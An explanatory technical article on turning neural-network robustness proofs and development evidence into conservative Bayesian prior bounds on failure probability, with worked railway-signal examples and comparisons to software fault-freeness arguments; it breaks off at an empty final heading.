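# Using formal robustness verification of neural networks to set prior bounds on their failure probability

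## Failure probability, robustness proofs and prior beliefs

Formal robustness verification is used to prove that a neural network gives the same answer to every input in a small region, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. Safety engineers, however, usually ask how often a component will fail in service. Standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the functional safety of electronic systems, express their requirements as probabilities of failure.

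*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposed using robustness proofs, along with other evidence from a network's development, to justify a belief about its failure probability before any operational testing. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that the network fails on at most one input in ten thousand. Test results would then raise or lower that confidence. The proposal draws on software reliability and machine learning, two fields that sometimes use different words for the same thing.

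### Failure probability

A classifier is a network that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Its failure probability, which reliability engineers abbreviate to pfd (probability of failure on demand), is the chance that it gives a wrong label to the next input from its intended use. The definition needs a true label f(x) for every input x, and it needs an operational profile Op(x), the probability that x is the input that comes next. If N(x) is the network's label, then

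pfd = Σ Op(x) · 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)]

The sum runs over all possible inputs, and the last factor equals 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right. For continuous inputs, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) write the same quantity as an integral in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*.

Suppose a network reads railway signals and only five images can ever occur.

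| Input | True label | Network's label | Op(x) | Error | Op(x) × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, clear day | red | red | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Green light, clear day | green | green | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light, rain | red | red | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light, low sun | red | green | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Green light, snow | green | red | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up to a pfd of 0.05. Machine-learning researchers would call this number the generalisation error, meaning the average loss on a new input. Under 0-1 loss, a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right label has a loss of 0, so the average loss is 0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 1, which has the same terms as the last column. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the two names interchangeably.

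The network is wrong on two of the five images, but its pfd is far below two fifths because those two images are rare. On a mountain line where low sun made up 0.30 of the profile and snow 0.20, the same network would have a pfd of 0.50. The failure probability therefore depends on both the network and the profile.

The single number also does not show which errors occur. Reading a red light as green is far more dangerous than the reverse, but both count equally in the sum. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) treats the two kinds of error separately for a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. It also counts each call to the monitor as one input, or demand, however many camera or laser readings went into it.

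### What a robustness proof establishes

A network N is locally robust at an input x, within distance d, if N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most d. For images, the usual distance is the largest change in any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a distance of 2/255 lets each value move by up to two steps. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so there are too many images within this distance to test one at a time (their number has more than two thousand digits).

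A verifier analyses the network's arithmetic instead. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit has two modes, and once the modes are fixed, the whole network is a linear function. An exact method represents each mode as a yes-or-no variable and passes the resulting constraints to a general-purpose solver, which searches the region for an input that gives some other label a score at least as high. If no such input exists, the network is robust there. Given enough time, the solver always determines whether one exists, but each unit that could be in either mode can double the number of combinations. Dong and colleagues say the main limitation of such solvers is that they scale poorly with the size of the network and its inputs.

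The alternative is to compute a range that is guaranteed to contain every value the network can produce in the region, but that may be too wide. This method is sound because the range leaves out no possible value, so it never proves a false property, though it may fail to prove a true one. For example, take a single input x between 0.4 and 0.6, and two units, h₁ = max(0, x − 0.5) and h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x). Suppose the current label leads its rival by 0.15 − h₁ − h₂. Each unit can reach 0.1, so a verifier that treats them separately can show only that the lead is at least 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, which doesn't rule out a change of label. But the two units are never positive together, so the lead never falls below 0.05. The verifier can prove this by splitting the region at x = 0.5, because one unit is always zero in each half.

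This kind of repeated splitting is called branch and bound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine it with fast bound computations on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also uses an exact solver on smaller networks.

Each task in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool can return one of three answers:

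- Proved: no input in the region changes the label. The region is then a verified region.
- Counterexample: the tool has found an input in the region that does change the label. Anyone can check this by running the network on it, whereas a proof has to be taken on trust in the tool unless the tool also supplies a certificate.
- Unknown: the tool ran out of time or its bounds stayed too loose. The network may or may not be robust there.

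Ladner and colleagues tested a network that was trained to be provably robust. They used 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and checked robustness within a distance of 2/255 of each image, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds for each. The network labelled 83.54% of the images correctly. For 66.04% of the images, the label was correct and α,β-CROWN proved that it stays the same everywhere within that distance. The tool timed out on 6.58%, so at least 10.9% of the images had the right label and a counterexample within that distance.

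That count depends on the true label of each photograph, whereas a robustness proof establishes only that the output is constant. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to everything, which is perfectly robust at every input and distance but useless. In the railway example, a network that always answered "red" would pass every robustness check and still have a pfd of 0.31, the total probability of the two green lights. Dong and colleagues therefore use astuteness, which is robustness to the true label, so that a region counts towards a low failure probability only if the network is both constant and correct there.

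### Two kinds of uncertainty

A network whose weights no longer change can still have a failure probability, because chance enters through its inputs. The network in the table will be wrong every time it is shown the red light in low sun, but nobody knows beforehand which circumstances will make it fail or when they will arise. This is aleatory uncertainty, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) call "uncertainty-in-the-world" in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, and the pfd measures it. They recall that software experts once objected that a probabilistic notion of reliability is meaningless because programs fail systematically, but the view that chance enters through the inputs prevailed.

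A second uncertainty concerns the pfd itself. One can read a pfd of 0.05 from the table because it lists every input and its true label. No such list exists for a real network, so its pfd is a fixed number that the assessor does not know. Bayesian statistics represents this epistemic uncertainty as a probability distribution over the pfd, which describes the assessor's beliefs. The distribution before testing is the prior, and Bayes' theorem combines it with the test results to give the posterior. More testing can narrow the assessor's beliefs, but it does not change the pfd.

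The statement Pr(pfd ≤ 10⁻⁴) = 0.9 therefore contains two kinds of probability. The 10⁻⁴ is a bound on the network's probability of failure in its intended use, and the 0.9 is someone's degree of confidence that the bound holds.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "confidence" means something radically different in classical statistics. If a network passes 4,603 independent tests, a classical statistician can claim 99% confidence that its pfd is at most 10⁻³. The claim means that a network with a higher pfd would have had less than a 1% chance of passing them all. It does not give the probability that the pfd is that low, which is what a Bayesian assessor wants.

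### Partial priors

A Bayesian calculation normally starts from a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible range of the pfd. Assessors often choose a convenient formula for it. The choice hardly matters when the data contain plenty of failures, but it matters a great deal when they contain few or none, as is expected of safety-critical systems. Two standard choices for someone who claims no prior knowledge are the uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near the two ends. After the same 1,000 failure-free tests, the uniform prior gives about 10% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, while the Jeffreys prior gives about 35%.

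Asking an expert for the whole prior distribution is not promising either. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, observe that people judge probabilities well where they make many predictions and soon learn the outcome, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees comparatively few products and never learns the true pfd of the reliable ones. According to Bishop and colleagues, even one or two points of such a distribution are hard to elicit.

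The alternative is to state only what the evidence supports. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, mention successful operation in other environments, detailed analysis of parts of the code and the quality of the development process as evidence of this sort. A partial prior leaves infinitely many complete priors possible, and conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) updates all of them and reports the worst result. In their framework for neural networks, Zhao and colleagues list four typical forms:

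- E[pfd] ≤ m, a bound on the mean of the prior;
- Pr(pfd ≤ ε) = θ, confidence θ in a bound ε;
- Pr(pfd = 0) = θ, confidence θ that the network never fails in its intended use;
- E[(1 − pfd)ⁿ] ≥ γ, a probability of at least γ of passing n tests.

The mean in the first form is the assessor's overall probability that the next input causes a failure, so it can be used directly in a risk calculation for a larger system, but it is hard to keep small. Bishop and colleagues show that an assessor who thinks a bound y has probability x of being wrong can be sure only that the mean is no higher than x + y − xy. With 90% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴, this limit is 0.10009. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt, because the worst case assigns all of that doubt to a network that always fails. To guarantee a mean no higher than 10⁻³ from the same bound, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence.

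The second form, a confidence bound, is closer to how engineers talk. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻³, partly because the developers had to meet level 3 of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508.

The third form is confidence that the system is fault-free. A reviewer may think that a simple, carefully checked program has a fair chance of being completely right, and Bishop and colleagues expect experts to find that easier to defend than the claim that a faulty program fails extremely rarely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use a slightly looser version, 95% confidence that a system contains no critical faults or very few. Confidence in fault-freeness is useful because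 it applies however long the system operates. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that must handle 10,000 independent demands over its lifetime. To be 90% sure of no failure, one would have to show either a pfd of at most 10⁻⁵ or 90% confidence that the system is fault-free. The second claim would give the same assurance over a million demands, and it would still apply if the frequency of each kind of input changed.

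A belief in the second or third form implies one in the fourth. With 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, the probability of passing 1,000 tests is at least 0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.81. With 90% confidence that the network is fault-free, the probability is at least 0.90 for any number of tests. The expression (1 − pfd)ⁿ assumes that the tests are independent, which Salako and Zhao note may not hold because inputs that cause failures can arrive in clusters. Successive frames from one camera are an example.

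All four forms concern the whole operational profile, but a robustness proof covers only a small region around one input and doesn't consider the true label. Which of these forms can a collection of such proofs support, and what values of m, ε, θ or γ would they justify?

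## The view that verified regions give a bound directly

The most direct way to turn robustness proofs into a partial prior is to work out how much of the network's use they cover. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the argument with inputs that lie along a line. A verifier proves a region around each known input, and the assessor calculates the probability, ε, that the next input falls outside every region. If the network is right everywhere inside the regions, it can fail only outside them, so its failure probability is at most ε. The assessor then assigns probability 1 − θ to one of the assumptions being false. The result is a prior of the second form, Pr(pfd ≤ ε) = θ.

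The known inputs do not have to be a random sample. Accuracy on training images usually overstates accuracy in use, because training fits the network to those images. A proof about the region around a training image does not have this bias, so developers can use all the labelled data they have.

### Deriving the bound

Call the known inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and let Bᵢ be the verified region around xᵢ. For any input x in Bᵢ, three equalities connect the network's label with the true label:

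N(x) = N(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) = f(x)

The verifier proved the first equality. The second holds if the network labels the centre correctly, and the third holds if every input in the region has the same true label as the centre. Together they mean the network labels x correctly.

Now let C be the set of all inputs that lie in at least one such region. The sum that defines the failure probability splits into two parts:

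pfd = Σ (x in C) Op(x) · 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] + Σ (x outside C) Op(x) · 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)]

The first part is zero, because the network makes no errors in C. In the second part the error factor is never more than 1, so

pfd ≤ Σ (x outside C) Op(x) = ε

The two sides are equal only if the network is wrong about every uncovered input that can occur. The argument is the same for continuous inputs, and it has four conditions:

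- Correct centres: the network must label each centre correctly, which someone has to check separately from the proof. Zhao and colleagues do not list this condition in their example, but several of the same researchers made it explicit a year later in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021).
- One true label per region: the distance d must be small enough that no input within d of a red signal is really a green one. This is one of the two assumptions that Zhao and colleagues name as open to doubt.
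- A sound verifier: this is the other assumption they name. A method that is sound on paper can still have unsound code, as Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed for earlier programs that certify a network's answers.
- A known operational profile: without it, nobody can calculate ε. Zhao and colleagues assume for illustration that all inputs are equally likely, and note that other profiles could take the place of this one.

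The deployed network must also be the one the verifier analysed. Zhao and colleagues limit their framework to networks whose weights stay fixed in operation.

The network does not have to be robust everywhere. If the verifier runs out of time on a region or finds a counterexample, the assessor leaves that region out, which raises ε. The regions can differ in size, and they can overlap as long as the assessor counts the shared part only once.

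Zhao and colleagues call the chance that the next input misses all the regions a "lower bound" on the generalisation error, but their formula correctly makes that chance an upper bound. They may have been thinking of the probability of a correct answer, which does have a lower bound of 1 − ε.

### An example on a line

Suppose a network labels a railway signal red or green from a single number between 0 and 1, which gives the signal's colour on a scale from red to green. Values below 0.5 are truly red and the rest are truly green. The developers have 20 labelled examples, at 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975. The network labels them all correctly, and a verifier proves that its answer stays the same within 0.024 of each one.

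Each of the 20 verified regions is an interval of length 0.048. The first runs from 0.001 to 0.049, the second from 0.051 to 0.099, and so on, so the regions do not overlap and together cover 20 × 0.048 = 0.96 of the line. The boundary between red and green lies in the gap between 0.499 and 0.501, so every region has a single true label. If all colours are equally likely, a colour falls outside the regions with probability 0.04, so the failure probability is at most 0.04.

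The real failure probability could be much lower. A network that switches from "red" to "green" at 0.4995 would pass all 20 checks and give a wrong answer only between 0.4995 and 0.5. Its failure probability would be 0.0005, 80 times smaller than the bound. The bound is loose because the argument treats every uncovered input as a failure.

Two changes show how much the bound depends on the conditions.

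| Situation | Calculation | Uncovered share |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 centres correct, uniform use | 1 − 20 × 0.048 | 0.04 |
| One centre misclassified, uniform use | 1 − 19 × 0.048 | 0.088 |
| All 20 centres correct, 30% of use in the gaps | 1 − 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the second row, the network wrongly answers "green" at 0.225, and the verifier proves that it does so throughout the interval from 0.201 to 0.249. The proof is valid, but the assessor can no longer count this interval as covered, because the network is wrong everywhere in it. This also gives a lower bound, so the failure probability must be between 0.048 and 0.088. An assessor who forgot to check the centres would have wrongly claimed that it was at most 0.04.

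The third row has the same network and proofs as the first, but the signals in service more often have colours between those of the developers' examples. This change alone raises the bound from 0.04 to 0.30.

A safety requirement might call for a bound of 10⁻⁴, which means the verified regions must cover 99.99% of use. When the inputs lie on a line, developers can get closer to this by adding examples in the gaps. But they can never reduce ε below the true failure probability, because no valid region contains an input that the network gets wrong. The network that switches at 0.4995 could not meet this requirement under uniform use, however many regions the verifier proved. With images, which have thousands of dimensions, small regions around known examples may miss nearly all the inputs that occur in use.

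### From the bound to a degree of belief

The derivation shows that the bound holds if the conditions do. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that all of them hold, so θ = 0.9. The bound might still be true if one of them fails, and the full expression is

Pr(pfd ≤ ε) = θ + (1 − θ) × Pr(pfd ≤ ε, given that a condition fails)

Zhao and colleagues write Pr(pfd ≤ ε) = θ, but this would be exact only if a failed condition always pushed the failure probability above ε, which it need not do. Suppose the verifier was wrong about one interval in the example, and the network mislabels a quarter of it. This adds 0.012 to the failure probability. If the only other errors are those between 0.4995 and 0.5, the total is 0.0125, still well below 0.04.

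The argument therefore supports Pr(pfd ≤ ε) ≥ θ. An assessor who thought the bound had an even chance of holding even if a condition failed could claim 95% confidence instead of 90%. An assessor with no opinion on that can claim only "at least 90%". Replacing the inequality with an equality in later calculations is usually conservative, because it leaves out some belief that would count in the network's favour.

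The value of θ has to allow for all the assessor's doubts together. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a centre has the wrong label, a 5% chance that the true label changes inside some region, a 2% chance that the verifier made a mistake, and a 2% chance that the real uncovered share is larger than ε. The chance that at least one of these is true is at most the sum of the four chances, 10%, even if they are dependent. The assessor can then use θ = 0.9.

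This becomes harder as the number of regions grows, because the argument needs every region to be valid. If each region independently has a one in a thousand chance of containing a second true label, there is a 98% chance that none of 20 regions does. For 10,000 regions that chance is less than 0.005%, so θ would be close to zero.

The assessor can avoid this problem by bounding the mean, which is the first form of partial prior. An invalid region can add at most its own share of use to the failure probability. If each region has a probability of at most q of being invalid, then

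E[pfd] ≤ ε + q(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.04 and q = 0.001, the limit is 0.04096 for any number of regions, even if the faults are not independent. On average, invalid regions add at most 0.00096 to the failure probability. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, the chance that they add 0.01 or more is at most 0.096. The assessor can therefore be at least 90.4% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.05. So a slightly weaker bound can keep a useful level of confidence when there are too many regions to be confident that all of them are valid.

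### The safety-argument template

Zhao and colleagues put this reasoning into a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. They draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which goals are claims, strategies are ways of arguing for them, and solutions are evidence.

The top goal is that the network is sufficiently safe. Below it is the goal that the network meets a required failure probability, which engineers derive from the needs of the larger system. The strategy for showing this is conservative Bayesian inference. That calculation needs a partial prior, and Zhao and colleagues provide a template for arguing that the prior is justified. For robustness proofs, the template has three parts:

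- a solution, which is the verification result and the bound pfd ≤ ε that follows from it;
- a sub-goal that states the confidence θ in that result;
- a sub-goal that online monitoring will check the assumptions while the network is in service.

In the railway example, the solution would contain the 20 proofs, the labels of the 20 centres and the calculation of ε = 0.04. The first sub-goal would contain the reasons for choosing θ = 0.9. Reviewers could then dispute the label evidence without repeating the verification.

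Zhao and colleagues describe the monitoring only briefly, as a comparison between the environment that the verification assumed and the real one. One simple check would be to count how many inputs fall outside the regions. If ε is 0.04, about 40 of the first 1,000 inputs should fall outside. If 70 did, the operational profile would almost certainly be wrong, since the chance of such a count with independent inputs is less than one in ten thousand. This check doesn't require the inputs' true labels, but without them it cannot detect a region that contains inputs with two different true labels.

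A monitor could also act on each input as it arrives. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* describes verified safe regions as potential "guards" for a network in service. If a guard passed every input outside the regions to a backup system, the uncovered share would become the probability of needing the backup. In the railway example, the guard would pass on 4% of inputs under uniform use. If all the conditions held, the network would make no errors on the rest.

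Zhao and colleagues leave the sub-goal about confidence most open, calling its rigorous development an open challenge. They suggest using statistics on how reliable verification tools have been and formal methods for eliciting expert judgement. In their view, every decision that relies on a safety case faces the same difficulty. This is fair, but θ still rests on judgement even when ε comes from an exact calculation. They do not work out ε or θ for any real network, and they leave case studies to future work. They also suggest using the same method for other properties, such as whether an explanation of the network's decision agrees with a human's.

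### Later uses and criticisms

Nobody has a formula for the operational profile of camera images, so an assessor would have to estimate the uncovered share from data. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, take a region in which the network makes no errors, draw a fresh random sample from the intended use, and count how many inputs fall inside. A standard statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns the count into a lower limit on the region's probability. If 960 of 1,000 fresh inputs were covered, the assessor could say with 95% confidence that the uncovered share is at most about 0.052. Showing that it is at most 10⁻⁴ with the same confidence would take about 30,000 inputs, all of them covered. Someone must collect these inputs but does not have to label them, because their distance from the centres shows whether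 they are covered.

Walker and Lomuscio combine the covered share with the error rate on a labelled test sample, rather than using it as a bound on its own, to tighten a theorem that limits the true error with a stated probability. This would be valuable when the verified regions hold only a fifth of use, since the direct argument would then give a useless bound of 0.8. However, their proof does not account for the chance variation in how many test inputs land in the region, and the resulting theorem can fail. For example, a network that is always wrong outside a verified region holding half of its use has a true error rate of 0.5. According to the theorem, the chance of measuring a rate below 0.48 in 10,000 tests is at most about 6 in a million, but the real chance is about 30 in a million. Their method of estimating coverage does not depend on that theorem.

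*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) estimates the probability that a random input is locally robust, allowing for a small proportion of exceptions near it. This probability resembles the covered share but measures something different. Like any measure of robustness alone, it cannot bound the failure probability without evidence about the labels.

Dong and colleagues object that verification gives only a yes-or-no answer. They consider a guarantee for the extreme case neither necessary nor realistic, since every practical application has some acceptable level of risk, and they would rather know what proportion of a region the network gets wrong. The direct argument is wasteful here because one counterexample can disqualify a whole region, however rarely that input occurs, unless the verifier succeeds with a smaller region.

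An assessor can give partial credit for partial verification. In their 2021 paper, Zhao and colleagues divide the input space into small cells and mostly estimate the error rate in each by sampling, but they also allow for proofs. If a proved region fills 90% of a cell, the assessor can assume that the network is wrong in the other 10%. They write that the error estimate should be the proportion of the cell that the robust region covers, but it has to be the proportion left uncovered, because otherwise a fully proved cell would count as always wrong. They describe the 2020 proposal as an "initial idea" that this method puts into practice.

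Verifiers can also calculate probabilities. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) computes guaranteed limits on the probability of each of the five possible answers of a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions. It does this for 25 randomly chosen inputs, letting two of the input values vary by up to 5% of their range. The 125 calculations took 21 seconds each on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. With limits like these, a region where the network usually but not always gives the right answer can still contribute to the bound on failure probability.

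*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for input regions where the output is certainly safe and others where it is certainly unsafe. If the safe regions hold 90% of the probability and the unsafe ones hold 3%, the chance of an unsafe output is between 3% and 10%. The method keeps dividing the input space to narrow that range. It still needs the probability distribution of the inputs and a definition of a safe output. A requirement such as "do not turn towards the other aircraft" can be written as a mathematical condition on the output, but there is no such formula for which photographs show a red light.

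When the true answer does follow from a formula, an assessor may be able to cover every feasible input. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method that divides the possible states of the world, such as the positions of a camera relative to the road, into tiles and works out the inputs that each tile can produce. For each tile, the method compares the range of true answers with the range of answers the network can give, and so bounds the largest possible error. The tiles cover every feasible input, so the uncovered share is zero and the operational profile no longer matters. The method requires a complete model of how states of the world produce inputs.

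The shape of the usual regions has also drawn criticism. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a region around a daytime image large enough to include the same scene at night also includes images that no camera could produce. The verifier must therefore rule out errors on inputs that add nothing to the covered share, and a single such error makes the proof fail.

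Ghalan and colleagues instead verify every blend of two simulated images from the same camera position, one clear and the other in fog, at night or in low sun. The network they study steers a car, so the property is a limit on how far the steering can drift. On one simulated road they covered 133 camera positions in minutes on a single graphics processor. They also found that a network can pass a check of only the two original images even when its worst steering error occurs at a blend between them. Their regions are closer to what a car's camera would see, but they are extremely thin, because a blend can vary in only one way, whereas a real image also varies with traffic, road wear and the position of the camera. The probability that the next real image is exactly one of these blends is practically zero, so such proofs would do little to reduce ε.

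Zhao and Huang, who were among the researchers behind the 2020 proposal, have since become more doubtful about what verification can guarantee. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), which they wrote with Bensalem, Cheng and others, argues that existing methods cannot give a network on its own the guarantees that safety-critical systems need. It proposes adding a runtime monitor that groups recorded inputs, or the network's internal representations of them, into boxes. For each box, the recorded inputs give an estimate of how often the network is wrong there. A second estimate gives the chance that a future input will fall into one of the boxes.

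They leave combining the two estimates to future work, but the basic form follows from the same split as before. The failure probability is at most the share of use outside the boxes plus the share inside multiplied by the error rate there. If the boxes held 96% of use and the network was wrong on at most 1% of the inputs in each, the bound would be 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0496. The 2020 argument is the special case in which the error rate inside is zero. Allowing some errors removes the need for a proof and for a single true label in each box, but the assessor then needs enough labelled inputs in every box to estimate the error rate there.

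## The view that the whole development process supports a prior

Developers verify a network's robustness only after they have defined the task, collected and labelled data, and designed and trained the network. Zhao and colleagues argue that this earlier work should also inform a prior belief about the failure probability. They split the generalisation error into three parts and match each part to the stages of development that affect it.

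### Three parts of the error

Before training, developers choose an architecture, which includes the number of layers and how they connect. Training then sets the network's weights. Let A be the set of all networks with the chosen architecture, one for each possible setting of the weights. Write G(N) for the error of the trained network, G(A) for the lowest error that networks in A can reach, and G* for the lowest error that any classifier can reach on the same inputs. Then

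G(N) = [G(N) − G(A)] + [G(A) − G*] + G*

- Estimation error, G(N) − G(A), is the gap between the trained network and the best network with the same architecture.
- Approximation error, G(A) − G*, is the gap between that best network and the best possible classifier.
- Bayes error, G*, is what remains even for the best possible classifier.

The equation holds for every network, because G(A) and G* cancel out.

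The Bayes error is above zero only if some inputs do not determine their label. Zhao and colleagues mention an image that different people label differently. However, their definition of the generalisation error gives every input exactly one true label f(x). The classifier f then makes no errors, so the Bayes error is always zero. Allowing for ambiguous inputs requires replacing the error factor in the sum with the probability that the true label differs from N(x).

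Suppose a network again reads a railway signal from a single number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, but sunlight now distorts some of the readings.

| Colour reading | Share of use | Actual signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.48 | 0.48 | always red |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.04 | red half the time, green half the time |
| 0.52 to 0.97 | 0.45 | always green |
| 0.97 to 1 | 0.03 | always red, seen through glare |

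The architecture allows only one switch from "red" to "green", and the trained network switches at 0.53. It is wrong on half of the ambiguous readings (0.02), on readings between 0.52 and 0.53 (0.01) and on readings with glare (0.03), so its failure probability is 0.06. The best network with one switch would switch between 0.48 and 0.52 and have an error of 0.05. The best possible classifier would also recognise the glare and have an error of 0.02. The estimation error is therefore 0.01, the approximation error 0.03 and the Bayes error 0.02.

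More training examples near the middle could remove the estimation error, and an architecture with a second switch could remove the approximation error. No change to the network can remove the other 0.02, which is the Bayes error. Bensalem and colleagues point out that although training cannot reduce the Bayes error, developers can lower it when they collect and prepare data. Here, a second camera out of the sun might make the ambiguous signals distinguishable.

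An ordinary test estimates only the total, 0.06. The decomposition shows where an improvement could come from, but not how large each part is.

### What each stage contributes

Zhao and colleagues use a simple six-stage model of development and match the stages to the errors in the second column below. They propose a form of prior only for verification and for construction and training combined, so the other entries in the last column show what evidence from the other stages could support in principle.

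| Stage | Error concerned | Evidence it leaves | Partial prior it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Bayes | definitions of the intended use and of each label | none alone, but it settles what counts as a failure |
| Data collection | Bayes | labels from several people and how often they disagree | a lower limit on the pfd |
| Model construction | approximation | reasons for the architecture, results with alternatives | confidence that the approximation error is zero or small |
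| Training | estimation | training loss, settings, accuracy on data kept aside | confidence that the estimation error is zero or small |
| Analysis of the trained model | the total | robustness proofs, counterexamples | Pr(pfd ≤ ε) = θ |
| Runtime monitoring | none | records of the inputs met in service | none new, but it can show that an earlier prior no longer applies |

The match is not exact. For example, collecting more data usually lowers the estimation error too.

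The lower limit from data collection can be useful early on, though it gives no assurance that a network is good enough. If the labels show that the Bayes error is at least 10⁻³, no network can meet a requirement of 10⁻⁴ on that task, and the developers need better sensors or a narrower intended use.

To bound the failure probability, an assessor needs upper limits on all three parts, because a limit on one part does not limit the sum. Suppose the assessor is 97% confident that the estimation error is at most 4 × 10⁻⁵, 96% confident that the approximation error is at most 3 × 10⁻⁵, and 97% confident that the Bayes error is at most 3 × 10⁻⁵. The limits add up to 10⁻⁴ and the doubts add up to 10%, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴.

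Nobody had a method for getting such numbers from most development activities when Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020. They called a quantitative link between activities other than verification and the generalisation error an open challenge. In their view, assessors would probably have to rely on expert judgement and past experience, such as a repository of networks developed in similar ways. Bensalem and colleagues restated the match between stages and errors in 2023 without attaching numbers to it. (Theorems that limit the error from training settings such as batch size are a partial exception, and they belong to learning theory.)

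For construction and training, Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor state some confidence that the estimation and approximation errors are both exactly zero, which avoids the need for a small non-zero limit. They took this idea from conventional software.

### Fault-freeness in conventional software

Standards for critical software require many checks during development, but it is hard to say what failure rate these checks achieve. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, explain that an assessor confident that a process leaves few defects would still not generally know how often those defects cause failures. A program with one fault can fail on every run or once in a million years. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, add that engineers know some methods work on average, but usually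 know nothing about how much those methods improved a particular system.

Bertolino and Strigini suggest that the checks serve to raise the chance that the software has no dangerous defects at all, rather than to lower a bound on its failure rate. In their experience, which they admit is limited, people who build or approve life-critical software think of an extra verification step this way.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, apply this reading to DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software. DO-178C sets 26 objectives for software at Level D and 71 for software at Level A, where failures would be most serious. Assessors do not expect the extra work to uncover faults, and would doubt the whole development process if it did. Rushby and colleagues conclude that the extra work is meant to increase confidence in one fixed property,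 that the software is fault-free.

This reading helps with claims about long periods of use. Let θ be the probability that the software is fault-free, and let q be its failure probability if it is not. The probability of no failure in T independent demands is

θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ᵀ

The second term shrinks as T grows, but the first stays the same. Bertolino and Strigini calculate the chance that each of three kinds of system will run for its whole life without failure, for various failure probabilities. The table compares their results for a pfd of 10⁻⁷ with a 90% chance of fault-freeness.

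| System | Demands over its life | No failure, if pfd = 10⁻⁷ | No failure, if 90% likely to be fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system in a nuclear plant | 60 | 0.999994 | at least 0.90 |
| Flight-critical system in one type of airliner | 3.6 million | 0.698 | at least 0.90 |
| Critical system in one model of car | 3 billion | about 0 | at least 0.90 |

For the nuclear plant, the bound on the pfd is the much better claim. For the airliner and the car, moderate confidence that the system has no faults gives more assurance than even a very low pfd.

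A high θ gives no information about q, though, and the consequences can be very bad if the software does contain a fault. Bertolino and Strigini recall that the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to make the mission fail. They therefore recommend realistic testing even for software that is probably fault-free, since a single test can rule out a defect of that kind. Strigini and Povyakalo later proved a theorem that combines such tests with confidence in fault-freeness.

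The argument is plausible only for some software. Bertolino and Strigini think a 90% chance of fault-freeness is believable if a program does something very simple, such as compare a sensor reading with a threshold, and its developers have checked it very carefully. It can also be believable for a more complex program if the claim covers only certain failures and someone has formally proved that these cannot happen. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, add that anyone who claims a rate of one failure in a billion hours seems to concede that the system has faults, which makes such a low rate hard to believe.

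Littlewood and Rushby describe two systems at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim they were all correct. It was required to have a pfd no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might have been able to claim it had no design faults.

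### Putting a number on it

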